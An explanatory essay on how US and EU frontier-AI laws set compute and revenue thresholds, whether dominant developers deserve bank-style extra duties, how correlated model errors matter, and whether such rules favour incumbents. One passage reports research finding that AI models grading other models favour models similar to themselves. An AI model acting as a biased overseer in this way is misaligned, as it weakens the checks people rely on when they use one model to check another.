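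The newest proposal, California's AB 1, would toughen SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December. According to her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it would replace SB 53's revenue test with a spending test, applying the strongest duties to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as in Europe.

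| Law or proposal | Training compute | Money test for the heaviest duties | How the tests combine | Main duties on large developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Both | Published safety framework; risk summaries | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue test close to California's | Both | As California, plus filings on ownership | Enacted |
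| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue test close to California's | Both | As New York, plus outside audits | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Close to the states' test; $50 million in revenue for any duty | Both | Safety framework; audits every six months by licensed auditors | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion | Compute plus either money test | Review by a government agency | Company proposal, June 2026 |
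| California AB 1 | 10^25 | Frontier AI research spending above $100 million | Both | Evaluators placed inside the company by the state | Introduced December 2026 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | AI research spending above $1 billion, past or planned | Spending alone | Left open | Proposal, July 2025 |

Only the last row doesn't use compute. The laws and the bills use compute to identify frontier developers and money to sort them, which is close to the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan saw as an intermediate step. A hybrid still misses very capable models trained with less compute, which was their worry. If a rich company builds a very capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations, none of the three state laws covers the model, and if the company has trained nothing larger, none of them covers the company either.

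The choice of financial threshold makes a large difference. Suppose the earlier company with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget has no other income and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, it has to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it does not need a safety framework. Anthropic's proposal and a billion-dollar spending trigger would both exempt it. AB 1 would put it in the top tier by a wide margin.

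SB 53 counts revenue of every kind, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and a $150 million AI budget would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a model above the threshold. Anthropic's version counts only revenue from AI and would not cover the chain. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a frontier model would have incident-reporting duties in California but none under the federal draft.

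Research spending seems a better test than revenue. It measures the activity that creates the danger, and it covers companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little. It is harder to verify, though, because companies have some freedom to decide which salaries and computers count as frontier research. If building a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as it did when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, a $100 million spending threshold would exempt hardly anyone who builds one independently. It would mainly exempt companies that had found a much cheaper method, whose models a regulator might most want to examine.

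AB 1 would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let California's Office of Emergency Services issue orders to contain an incident. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that the existing definition of an incident is too narrow. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured, so it is unclear whether the law required developers to report any of the past year's incidents, including an attack that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

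These duties aim at prevention as well as disclosure, and the bill's lower thresholds fit that aim. Experts who can serve as embedded evaluators are also scarce, which gives the state a reason to limit them to a few companies. Mowshowitz reports that California's attorney general co-sponsors both AB 1 and a companion bill that would limit the pace of development.

New York and Illinois are stricter than California in smaller ways. Both require incident reports within 72 hours, and both allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The federal draft would allow fines of $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. Its auditors would need a federal licence and would follow rules set by an enlarged Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Bullock considers this a much sounder basis for audits than Illinois has, though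 he finds it unclear what would happen to a company that ignored an auditor's advice.

The federal draft would also impose a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably suspend the three state laws in the table. At least one frontier developer wants Congress to do something similar. Its June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews, would copy the three state laws into federal law and then override the states. Either plan would apply the size trigger nationwide, at least for a time.

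### One rule for all the large developers

These laws and proposals separate large developers from small ones at a fixed dollar threshold and treat everyone above it alike, regardless of who leads the market. OpenAI, with more than a billion weekly users, has the same duties under SB 53 as xAI, which has far fewer. If ten companies pass $500 million in revenue, the heavier duties bind all ten. A law aimed at dominance would have to compare the companies and might bind only one of them.

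If the law places the same duties on every large developer, none of them loses business to another because of it. They can lose business because of the law only to companies too small to be covered, most of which have weaker products or much less computing power to serve customers.

A fixed revenue threshold gives companies just below it a reason to stay there. If the heavier duties cost $15 million a year, a developer expecting revenue of $499 million could lose money by making another $2 million in sales, because crossing the threshold would cost far more than the sales brought in. It might delay a contract until January or keep part of its business in a company it does not control. Legislators could weaken this incentive by phasing the duties in as revenue grows, but the American laws apply them all at once.

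Duties can still differ between large developers under SB 53, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework. A developer that promises to delay a release until outside experts have tested the model must do so unless it amends the framework and publishes its reasons. A rival that made no such promise can release its model at once. The developer that promises the most therefore has the heaviest legal burden, whatever its market share.

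## The case for extra duties on the most widely used developers

A faulty update to ChatGPT would affect far more people than one to xAI's Grok, yet SB 53 treats their developers alike. Supporters of a tier based on reach would keep a common minimum for all developers and add duties for those on which much of the economy relies. Their argument is about dependence more than size. If most of a country's hospitals, banks and call centres ran on one developer's models, a bad update, an outage or a successful attack would hit all of them at once.

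A business that builds on one model cannot quickly switch to another. It writes instructions to suit the model, connects the model to its records and learns which mistakes to look for. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the business has to repeat much of this work before it can switch safely.

Vipra and Korinek made an early version of this argument in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), when ChatGPT was the clear market leader. They warned that products built on a model can inherit its errors, and that an attacker who tampers with the training data can affect every version customers have adapted. A developer can also withdraw access, perhaps because it has begun to compete with its customers.

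The two economists expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could, because training costs a great deal and serving each extra customer costs little. That had not happened by late 2026, when three developers were alternating in first place. But even without a monopoly, the argument applies to any developer that many essential services cannot easily replace.

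### Why it matters that failures coincide

Concentration does not in itself make failures more frequent. Suppose, with invented figures, that any developer's service fails on 1 day in 100. Each business then loses service on 1 day in 100, whether one developer serves the whole economy or ten developers serve a tenth each. Concentration does extra harm only if an outage across the whole economy on one day is worse than outages across a tenth of it on each of ten days.

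It often is. When one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can go to the next hospital, but that doesn't help if every hospital has the same problem. One simple way to represent this is to let the damage rise with the square of the share of the economy that has lost service:

damage per day = $10 billion × (share affected)².

With a single developer, the expected damage is 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million a day. With ten developers that fail independently, it is about $11 million. If damage rose only in proportion to the share affected, expected damage would be $100 million a day in both cases, and a developer's market position would add no danger beyond its number of users. The case for extra duties is therefore strongest for services that normally back each other up.

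Popularity also attracts some attackers. A criminal who wants to attack a model's customers, rather than get the model's help, has reason to study the most popular model, because a trick that makes it leak confidential records may work against thousands of businesses.

### How regulators score systemically important banks

Bank regulators have a method for setting duties according to how much damage a failure would do. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, describes it in *Global systemically important banks*. The method starts from the harm to others caused by banks that people believe governments will not allow to fail. Every bank must have a minimum amount of capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses before creditors bear any, and the most important banks must have more. According to France's central bank, the Banque de France, this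 surcharge came into force in 2016 and has applied in full since 2019.

Supervisors score each bank in five categories, which count equally:

- Size covers the bank's total lending, investments and other exposures.
- Interconnectedness covers its dealings with other financial institutions.
- Substitutability concerns how hard it would be to replace services such as processing payments.
- Complexity covers derivatives and assets that are hard to value.
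- Cross-border activity covers its business abroad.

Within these categories, supervisors use 13 indicators. For each one, they divide the bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3 per cent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. If it scores 250, 400, 350 and 200 in the other four categories, its overall score is the average of the five, 300. The sample has 76 banks, so the average score is about 132. The surcharge starts at 130, so it applies roughly to banks of above-average importance among banks that are already large.

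Supervisors then sort the banks into buckets. The table combines the surcharges from the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* with the November 2026 list of banks reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
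| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including HSBC and Citigroup |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets adjusted so that riskier ones count for more. A bank with a score of 300 and $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets needs an extra $15 billion of capital. If it falls short, it must agree on a plan to restore the capital and accept limits on its dividends.

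The Basel Committee keeps the top bucket empty to discourage the largest bank from growing more important. If a bank ever enters it, the Committee will add a sixth bucket with a surcharge of 4.5 per cent. A bank that moves up has 12 months to meet the higher surcharge, while one that moves down normally gets the lower surcharge immediately. In 2026 BNP Paribas moved up and Japan's MUFG moved down. Changes in complexity had the largest effect on scores that year, so the ranking does not depend on size alone. The Committee notes that supervisors can also use their own judgement alongside the formula.

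The Committee explains the logic most clearly in its principles for banks that matter mainly to one country. These banks would do more damage than others if they failed, so regulators should make their failure less likely. If one bank's failure would do ten times as much damage as another's, it must be a tenth as likely for the expected harm to be equal.

### Scoring two AI developers

The same arithmetic works for AI developers if a regulator can find suitable measures. Suppose the regulator compares eight developers, including two invented companies, Alder and Birch, whose models are equally capable.

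| Bank category | Possible measure for AI | Alder's share | Birch's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Text processed by the models | 40% | 6% |
| Interconnectedness | Other companies' products that run on the models | 45% | 4% |
| Substitutability | Essential services with no tested replacement | 50% | 8% |
| Complexity | Tasks that AI agents carry out without human approval | 30% | 5% |
| Cross-border activity | Use outside the home country | 30% | 2% |
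| Average | | 39% | 5% |
| Score | | 3,900 | 500 |

The average score among eight developers is 1,250, so the banks' cut-off of 130 would cover nearly all of them. A regulator might instead start the extra duties at 1,000 and add more for each additional 1,000.

| Score | Duties added at this step |
|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | None beyond the common minimum |
| 1,000–1,999 | Report outages; give six months' notice before withdrawing a model |
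| 2,000–2,999 | Try each update on 1 per cent of customers first; keep the old version ready |
| 3,000–3,999 | Hold yearly drills in which essential services switch to another supplier |
| 4,000 and above | Accept permanent inspectors |

Alder would have the duties in the second, third and fourth rows, and Birch would have only the minimum. Suppose Birch then wins contracts to run emergency dispatch across the country, and its share of essential services without a replacement rises from 8 to 48 per cent. Its score becomes 1,300, which takes it into the first step although it still has few users. A simple count of users would not have shown this. But averaging understates the risk, because Birch could now bring down most emergency dispatch while having only the lightest extra duties. A regulator would need some discretion to move it to a higher step.

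Vipra and Korinek also drew on bank capital rules and suggested requiring developers to make "proportional investments in safety research". Spending is easy to raise in steps, but safety research helps only if it finds or prevents the problem, whereas capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it. Rules about updates and replacements are closer to capital, since they limit the damage from failures nobody foresaw.

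The timetable used for banks would be too slow for AI. Supervisors use year-end figures to publish a list the following November, and a bank that moves up then has another 12 months to meet its heavier duties. Nearly two years can therefore pass between the measurement and the date the duties take effect. Claude's mobile audience grew about seventeenfold in one year, so an AI regulator would probably need quarterly figures and shorter deadlines.

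### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

When many people use the same model, they may be worse off even if it never breaks down. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two hypothetical firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluators or a somewhat more accurate algorithm. The human rankings are independent, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

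When two firms can use the same algorithm to rank job candidates, under fairly general conditions there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither used it. If both use it, they share one list, so the second firm to hire has to take the next name on it without getting a second opinion.

The proof considers an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluators. Let F be the expected value of the first hire when that firm uses its own evaluators. Let S(algorithm) and S(human) be the expected value of the second hire when the second firm uses its own evaluators and the first has used the algorithm or its own evaluators. Then

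total value if both use the algorithm = F + S(algorithm),

total value if both use human evaluators = F + S(human).

The first line follows from the indifference. S(human) is larger because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind, so the total is higher with human evaluators. If the algorithm is very slightly better than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but the total is still lower than with human evaluators.

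The loss disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, does not seem to pose a grave risk there. The result also gives little support to extra safety testing for a dominant developer, because the loss comes from many firms sharing one list and would remain even if the developer tested its algorithm perfectly.

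### Rival developers' models make many of the same mistakes

The argument for singling out a dominant developer assumes that its competitors' models would fail at different times and in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested part of that assumption by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

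Results from two public leaderboards show that AI models often choose the same wrong answer. The first leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. The second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. There the models agreed 42 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent by chance. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

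The researchers then simulated employers who use language models to screen applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interview. If every employer used the same model, the figure would be 75 per cent, because they would all pick the same people. Using different models from a single company was only somewhat worse than using models from several companies. The number of people who rely on one model may therefore matter more than the number who rely on one developer.

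Diversity can also reduce accuracy. In a fuller simulation of the job market, employers made the best hires when they used recent models from each company, even though those models made similar mistakes. Pushing customers towards weaker models to spread the risk could make their decisions worse.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, using the measure

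similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A similarity score of 0 means two models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Two models that each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right would agree about 65 per cent of the time by chance, so if they agree 80 per cent of the time, their score is about 0.42. The more capable models were more similar. When models graded other models' answers, they also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A hospital that checks one developer's model with a rival's may therefore get less protection than it expects.

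Similar problems appear in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus obtained 48 programs, all written to the same specification, from five coding agents using 23 models. The programs shared many faults.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data and allowed for the difficulty of each question, since independent models will often fail on the same hard ones. Much of the apparent correlation vanished, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the paper had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions that exposed a blind spot shared by every model would look difficult. On the larger and more varied leaderboard, it still found groups of models that behaved alike, apparently because they shared developers,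 model families or training methods. It could not establish whether the smaller leaderboard showed real independence or a shared weakness.

If rival developers' models do share many errors, the case for singling out one developer is weaker. Suppose the correlation between the failures of any two of the ten developers in the earlier example is 0.5, where 0 means they fail independently and 1 means they always fail together. The expected damage rises from $11 million to about $55 million a day, more than half the figure for a single developer. (The leaderboard results do not show the real correlation.) Extra testing of the market leader would also leave the same flaws in its competitors' models.

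These studies concern wrong answers, not outages. A botched update, a break-in or a decision to withdraw a model usually affects one company, unless several developers rent computers from the same cloud provider. Extra duties for the most widely used developers are therefore easier to justify for security and continuity of service than for finding flaws in a model's judgement, which all developers of comparable models should look for.

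### Reach and responsibility in European law

The EU's AI Act already includes reach among the criteria the European Commission uses when it considers designating a model as one with systemic risk. Annex XIII lists seven criteria. Five concern the model itself: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and measured abilities. The sixth is whether the model has a high impact on the European market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The seventh is the number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no threshold.

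Crossing the 10,000 mark establishes that a model has a high impact through its reach, but the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it as part of the more heavily regulated group. Designation brings the same duties as crossing the compute threshold, so these criteria add nothing for a popular model already over that threshold. They matter mainly for a model that took little compute to train and then became popular.

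The European threshold is also too low to identify a market leader. OpenAI has reported more than two million business users worldwide, 200 times the threshold. The count also measures how widely a model is available rather than how much its users depend on it, so a shop that never uses its account counts as much as a hospital that cannot work without the model. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act, a separate European law on online services, also depends on user numbers.

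European competition law comes closer to the idea that a leading company has duties its rivals do not. In *Michelin* (1983), the European Court of Justice considered discounts that a tyre maker's Dutch subsidiary gave dealers, tied to individual sales targets. The Court held that being dominant is not wrong in itself, but that a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. Such a company may have to avoid discounts that a small rival can offer.

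This is a useful precedent for the idea that a company's position can change its duties. But the responsibility is to protect competition, so a dominant developer that didn't test whether its models could help people make biological weapons would breach it only if the conduct also harmed competition. Legislators would have to write a separate law to require more tests.

### Does a large developer's reputation make extra duties unnecessary?

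A developer with a billion users already has a great deal to lose from a scandal, so it may take precautions without any legal duty. That motive is stronger when customers can leave. If a serious failure would cost the public $20 billion, a precaution that reduced its annual probability from 5 to 1 per cent would spare the public an expected $800 million a year in harm. Suppose the precaution costs the developer $50 million a year. If the failure would also cost the developer $3 billion in lost business, the precaution is worth $120 million a year to the developer, which has a financial reason to pay for it. If most customers cannot leave and the developer would lose only $300 million, the precaution is worth only $12 million a year to the developer, which then has no financial reason to pay for it.

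Reputation therefore protects the public least when customers are most dependent, which is also when a failure would do the most damage. Vipra and Korinek likewise expected companies to invest less in quality when customers could not easily switch. But they also thought concentration might help, because competitors in a race may release models too early and neglect safety research, while a company with a secure lead can wait, and because a few developers are easier to monitor than many. However, a dominant company's profits could also pay for faster progress towards more dangerous models. Theory does not settle which effect is stronger, and developers' safety records, which differ widely, are better evidence.

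Dependence can also weaken the regulator. If hospitals and payment systems run on an unsafe model, ordering it off the market might do more immediate harm than leaving it in place, and the developer would know this. Regulators face much the same problem with banks that governments dare not let fail. Regular drills in which essential services switch to another supplier would make the threat of withdrawal more credible, and they matter most for developers whose models are hardest to replace.

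## The case that heavier duties protect incumbents

Opponents of tiered duties expect the largest developers to gain from them. A leading company can ask for rules that it can afford and its challengers can't, and officials who know less about AI than the company does may let it write the details. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or its biggest members, turns regulation to its own advantage. George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites later work suggesting that companies can also capture the auditors on whom regulators rely.

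### The charge against Anthropic

The best-known critic is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to be President Trump's "AI czar". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* reports that in August 2026 Sacks repeated his charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Such rules, he says, would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors. Sacks also predicted that a new agency, which he compared to the American offices that license drivers, would make models wait in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. He would rather rely on product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm from defective products, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But lawsuits deter a start-up with little money less than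 a large company, because the start-up has little to lose.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks criticized its threshold of 10^25 training operations. In a post partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added on 30 November that the threshold was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models, and that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily.

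The conservative commentator Bolt (2026) put the objection more bluntly in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, warning that regulation could cement the dominance of the big technology companies. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, instead calls for light regulation to protect innovation.

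Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in August that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company's June framework would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. If that is right, no start-up would have to pay for compliance.

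President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, but for nearly the opposite reason. He asked why industry leaders would want rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Rules that bankrupted the leaders would hardly entrench them, so anyone who makes both objections has to explain which companies would bear the cost.

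### How a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies

Sacks's claim about start-ups holds or fails depending on whether Congress combines the compute threshold with a test of revenue or spending. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the June framework, would cover only developers that meet both tests. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt however much computing it used. If Congress adopted the compute threshold alone, its exemption would depend on the price of computing.

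Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations would then take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, while a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1.4 billion. If the price of computing halves every two years, the smaller run will cost about $3.5 million after four years, which many start-ups could afford.

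So Sacks has a good case against a fixed compute threshold used alone. His case against the June framework is weaker, because a company with $500 million in AI revenue is no longer a struggling start-up. Legislators could also raise the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. That would keep the number of covered companies small but exempt models that were once at the frontier and may still be dangerous.

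### Regulators who depend on the companies

Safety advocates criticised the same draft bill as too weak. It would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, from a narrow list of causes, of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer.

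The provisions on outside evaluators bear most directly on capture. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours, but the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify their own competence and that the department could never set standards for them. In July, after publishing their June draft, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim prefers because it would license evaluators.

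Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A regulator could then go easy on a developer without being corrupt, because it may never hear of a problem that the evaluator missed or played down. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's ideas would look like as a bill. He accepted that parts of the draft needed work, including the limits on state laws.

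OpenAI, like Anthropic, has close access to legislators. It published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Small developers rarely get such meetings. This gives the dominant developers more influence over the wording of legislation, though it doesn't prove that they use it against their rivals.

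Sacks feared that the duties would cost start-ups too much, while Hashim and Mowshowitz feared that they would be too light for Anthropic. Duties that cost little to meet can't do much to keep start-ups out of the market. But a weak federal law could still favour the leaders if it overrode stricter state laws that would otherwise apply to them. The worst law would burden small companies with a great deal of paperwork while doing little to protect the public.

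### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on a single day. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each said he agreed. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. A court would have to decide whether such statements amount to an agreement or only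 show that four executives held similar views.

The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may lobby for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids rivals to agree not to compete. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety discussions between companies, while Altman said that the work need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that he would never agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. The summary of the Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) similarly accuses unnamed people of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can "form a cartel".

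American courts have protected joint lobbying from most antitrust claims since a 1961 Supreme Court case in which railways had campaigned for laws that hurt the trucking industry. Companies can therefore usually campaign together for a law that burdens their competitors, even for profit, though a private agreement between them to slow down may be illegal even if it is meant to improve safety. A victory for the subscribers would do nothing to prevent regulatory capture, and might encourage it by leaving lobbying for legislation as the companies' only legally safe way to coordinate.

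### What fixed costs do to small companies

If a developer spends a fixed amount F on compliance and sells q units of its product, then

compliance cost per unit = F ÷ q.

Suppose F is $15 million a year, the cost of the hypothetical safety package from earlier. A large developer sells 1,000 trillion tokens of text a year and a small one sells 5 trillion. The package costs the large developer 1.5 cents per million tokens and the small one $3. If both charge $5 per million tokens, that is 0.3 per cent of the large developer's revenue and 60 per cent of the small one's.

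A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so the small developer has no immediate reason to raise its price. But it does have to decide whether to stay in business. If it keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales after other costs, it needs $75 million in revenue to pay for the package and break even.

Few developers publish what compliance costs them. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated some costs of the planned AI Act for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. By their estimate, a quality management system, the internal procedures for following the rules, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. At the top of the range, the first year would cost roughly half a million dollars. Frontier duties should cost far more, since they include tests for dangerous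 abilities and protection against theft by foreign governments. The table therefore adds the hypothetical $15 million package and a deliberately high figure of $100 million.

| Annual revenue | Compliance costs $0.5 million | Compliance costs $15 million | Compliance costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million (start-up) | 1.7% | 50% | 333% |
| $500 million (at the usual American threshold) | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |
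| $40 billion (OpenAI's pace in late 2026) | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.25% |
| $68 billion (Anthropic's pace in late 2026) | 0.0007% | 0.02% | 0.15% |

These figures support the critics of uniform rules. They also support Amodei's reply, because an exemption reduces the start-up's cost to zero while the leaders still pay. But the exemption does little to help the start-up overtake them. Even $100 million a year would be trivial for Anthropic, and removing the same cost from a rival wouldn't give that rival the computing power or customers it lacks. Kahn reports that Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing.

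Waiting for approval could cost the leading developers much more than paperwork would. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter by 10 per cent, each month of delay would cost it nearly $570 million in sales, almost 40 times the annual cost of the package. A start-up that spends $10 million a month would lose less money during a three-month queue but might run out of cash. Sacks's worry about queues is more serious than his worry about compliance costs, at least for a law that requires approval before release, which SB 53 does not.

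Brock and Evans gave the standard theoretical case for lighter duties on small firms in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985). A firm pays fixed costs to comply with a rule, and the government pays fixed costs to enforce it. The benefit of regulating a small firm may not cover those costs, so an efficient regulator may ask less of it. This argument applies best when a small firm can do only a little harm, so it fits bad medical advice from an unpopular chatbot much better than help with a biological weapon.

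Kahn concedes that big restaurant chains probably cope with regulation more easily than family businesses do, but observes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that fixed costs and competition can coexist. But restaurants are cheap to open and losing one makes little difference to the city's diners, whereas customers would notice if a rule drove out one of the few companies able to challenge the three leading AI developers.

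### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a test of broadly uniform rules, because its main duties apply to companies of every size, with limited exemptions for small organisations. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018.

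In the week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares, which gives large vendors extra weight. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most relative to the others.

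The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, although they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The study counted how many websites used each vendor, not its revenue, so it can't show how much business the smaller vendors lost.

Customers' fear of liability may protect incumbents more than fixed costs do. The GDPR can make website operators responsible for what their vendors do with personal data, which gives cautious operators a reason to keep well-known vendors and drop obscure ones. An AI law that made hospitals or banks responsible for their developer's failures might have a similar effect. Exempting small developers from paperwork wouldn't help them much then, because their customers would still worry about being held responsible.

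### Which companies pay the largest share

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023) estimates that, across the American economy, an average of 1.34 per cent of the wage bill went on following government rules. The estimate is based on records of the occupations in individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 and descriptions of what people in each occupation do.

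The share rose with size until a workplace had about 500 employees and then fell, whereas F ÷ q would suggest a fall throughout. One likely explanation is that small workplaces escape many rules, through exemptions or weak enforcement, while the largest can spread their costs over more staff. Mid-sized workplaces have most of the duties but fewer staff to spread the costs over.

That counts against a low threshold for AI duties, because it would catch growing companies when compliance takes the largest share of their income. But the study covers wages but not the cost of consultants, equipment or delay, and the pattern across workplaces doesn't prove that size caused the difference. Headcount is also a poor measure of an AI company, since a developer with 500 employees could earn billions of dollars.

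### Stopping just below the line

A sharp threshold discourages growth more when the duties cost more. Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent margin and the $15 million package becomes compulsory at $500 million in revenue. Just below the threshold, the developer makes a profit of $100 million. It makes less than that at any revenue between $500 million and $575 million, so modest growth would leave it worse off. If the duties cost $100 million, it would have to double its revenue to $1 billion to make the same profit as before.

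If the $15 million instead phased in evenly between $500 million and $1 billion in revenue, each extra dollar of sales in that range would add 3 cents of compliance costs and leave 17 cents of profit. If the duties cost $100 million, the same phase-in would take all 20 cents of profit, so more expensive duties need a longer phase-in.

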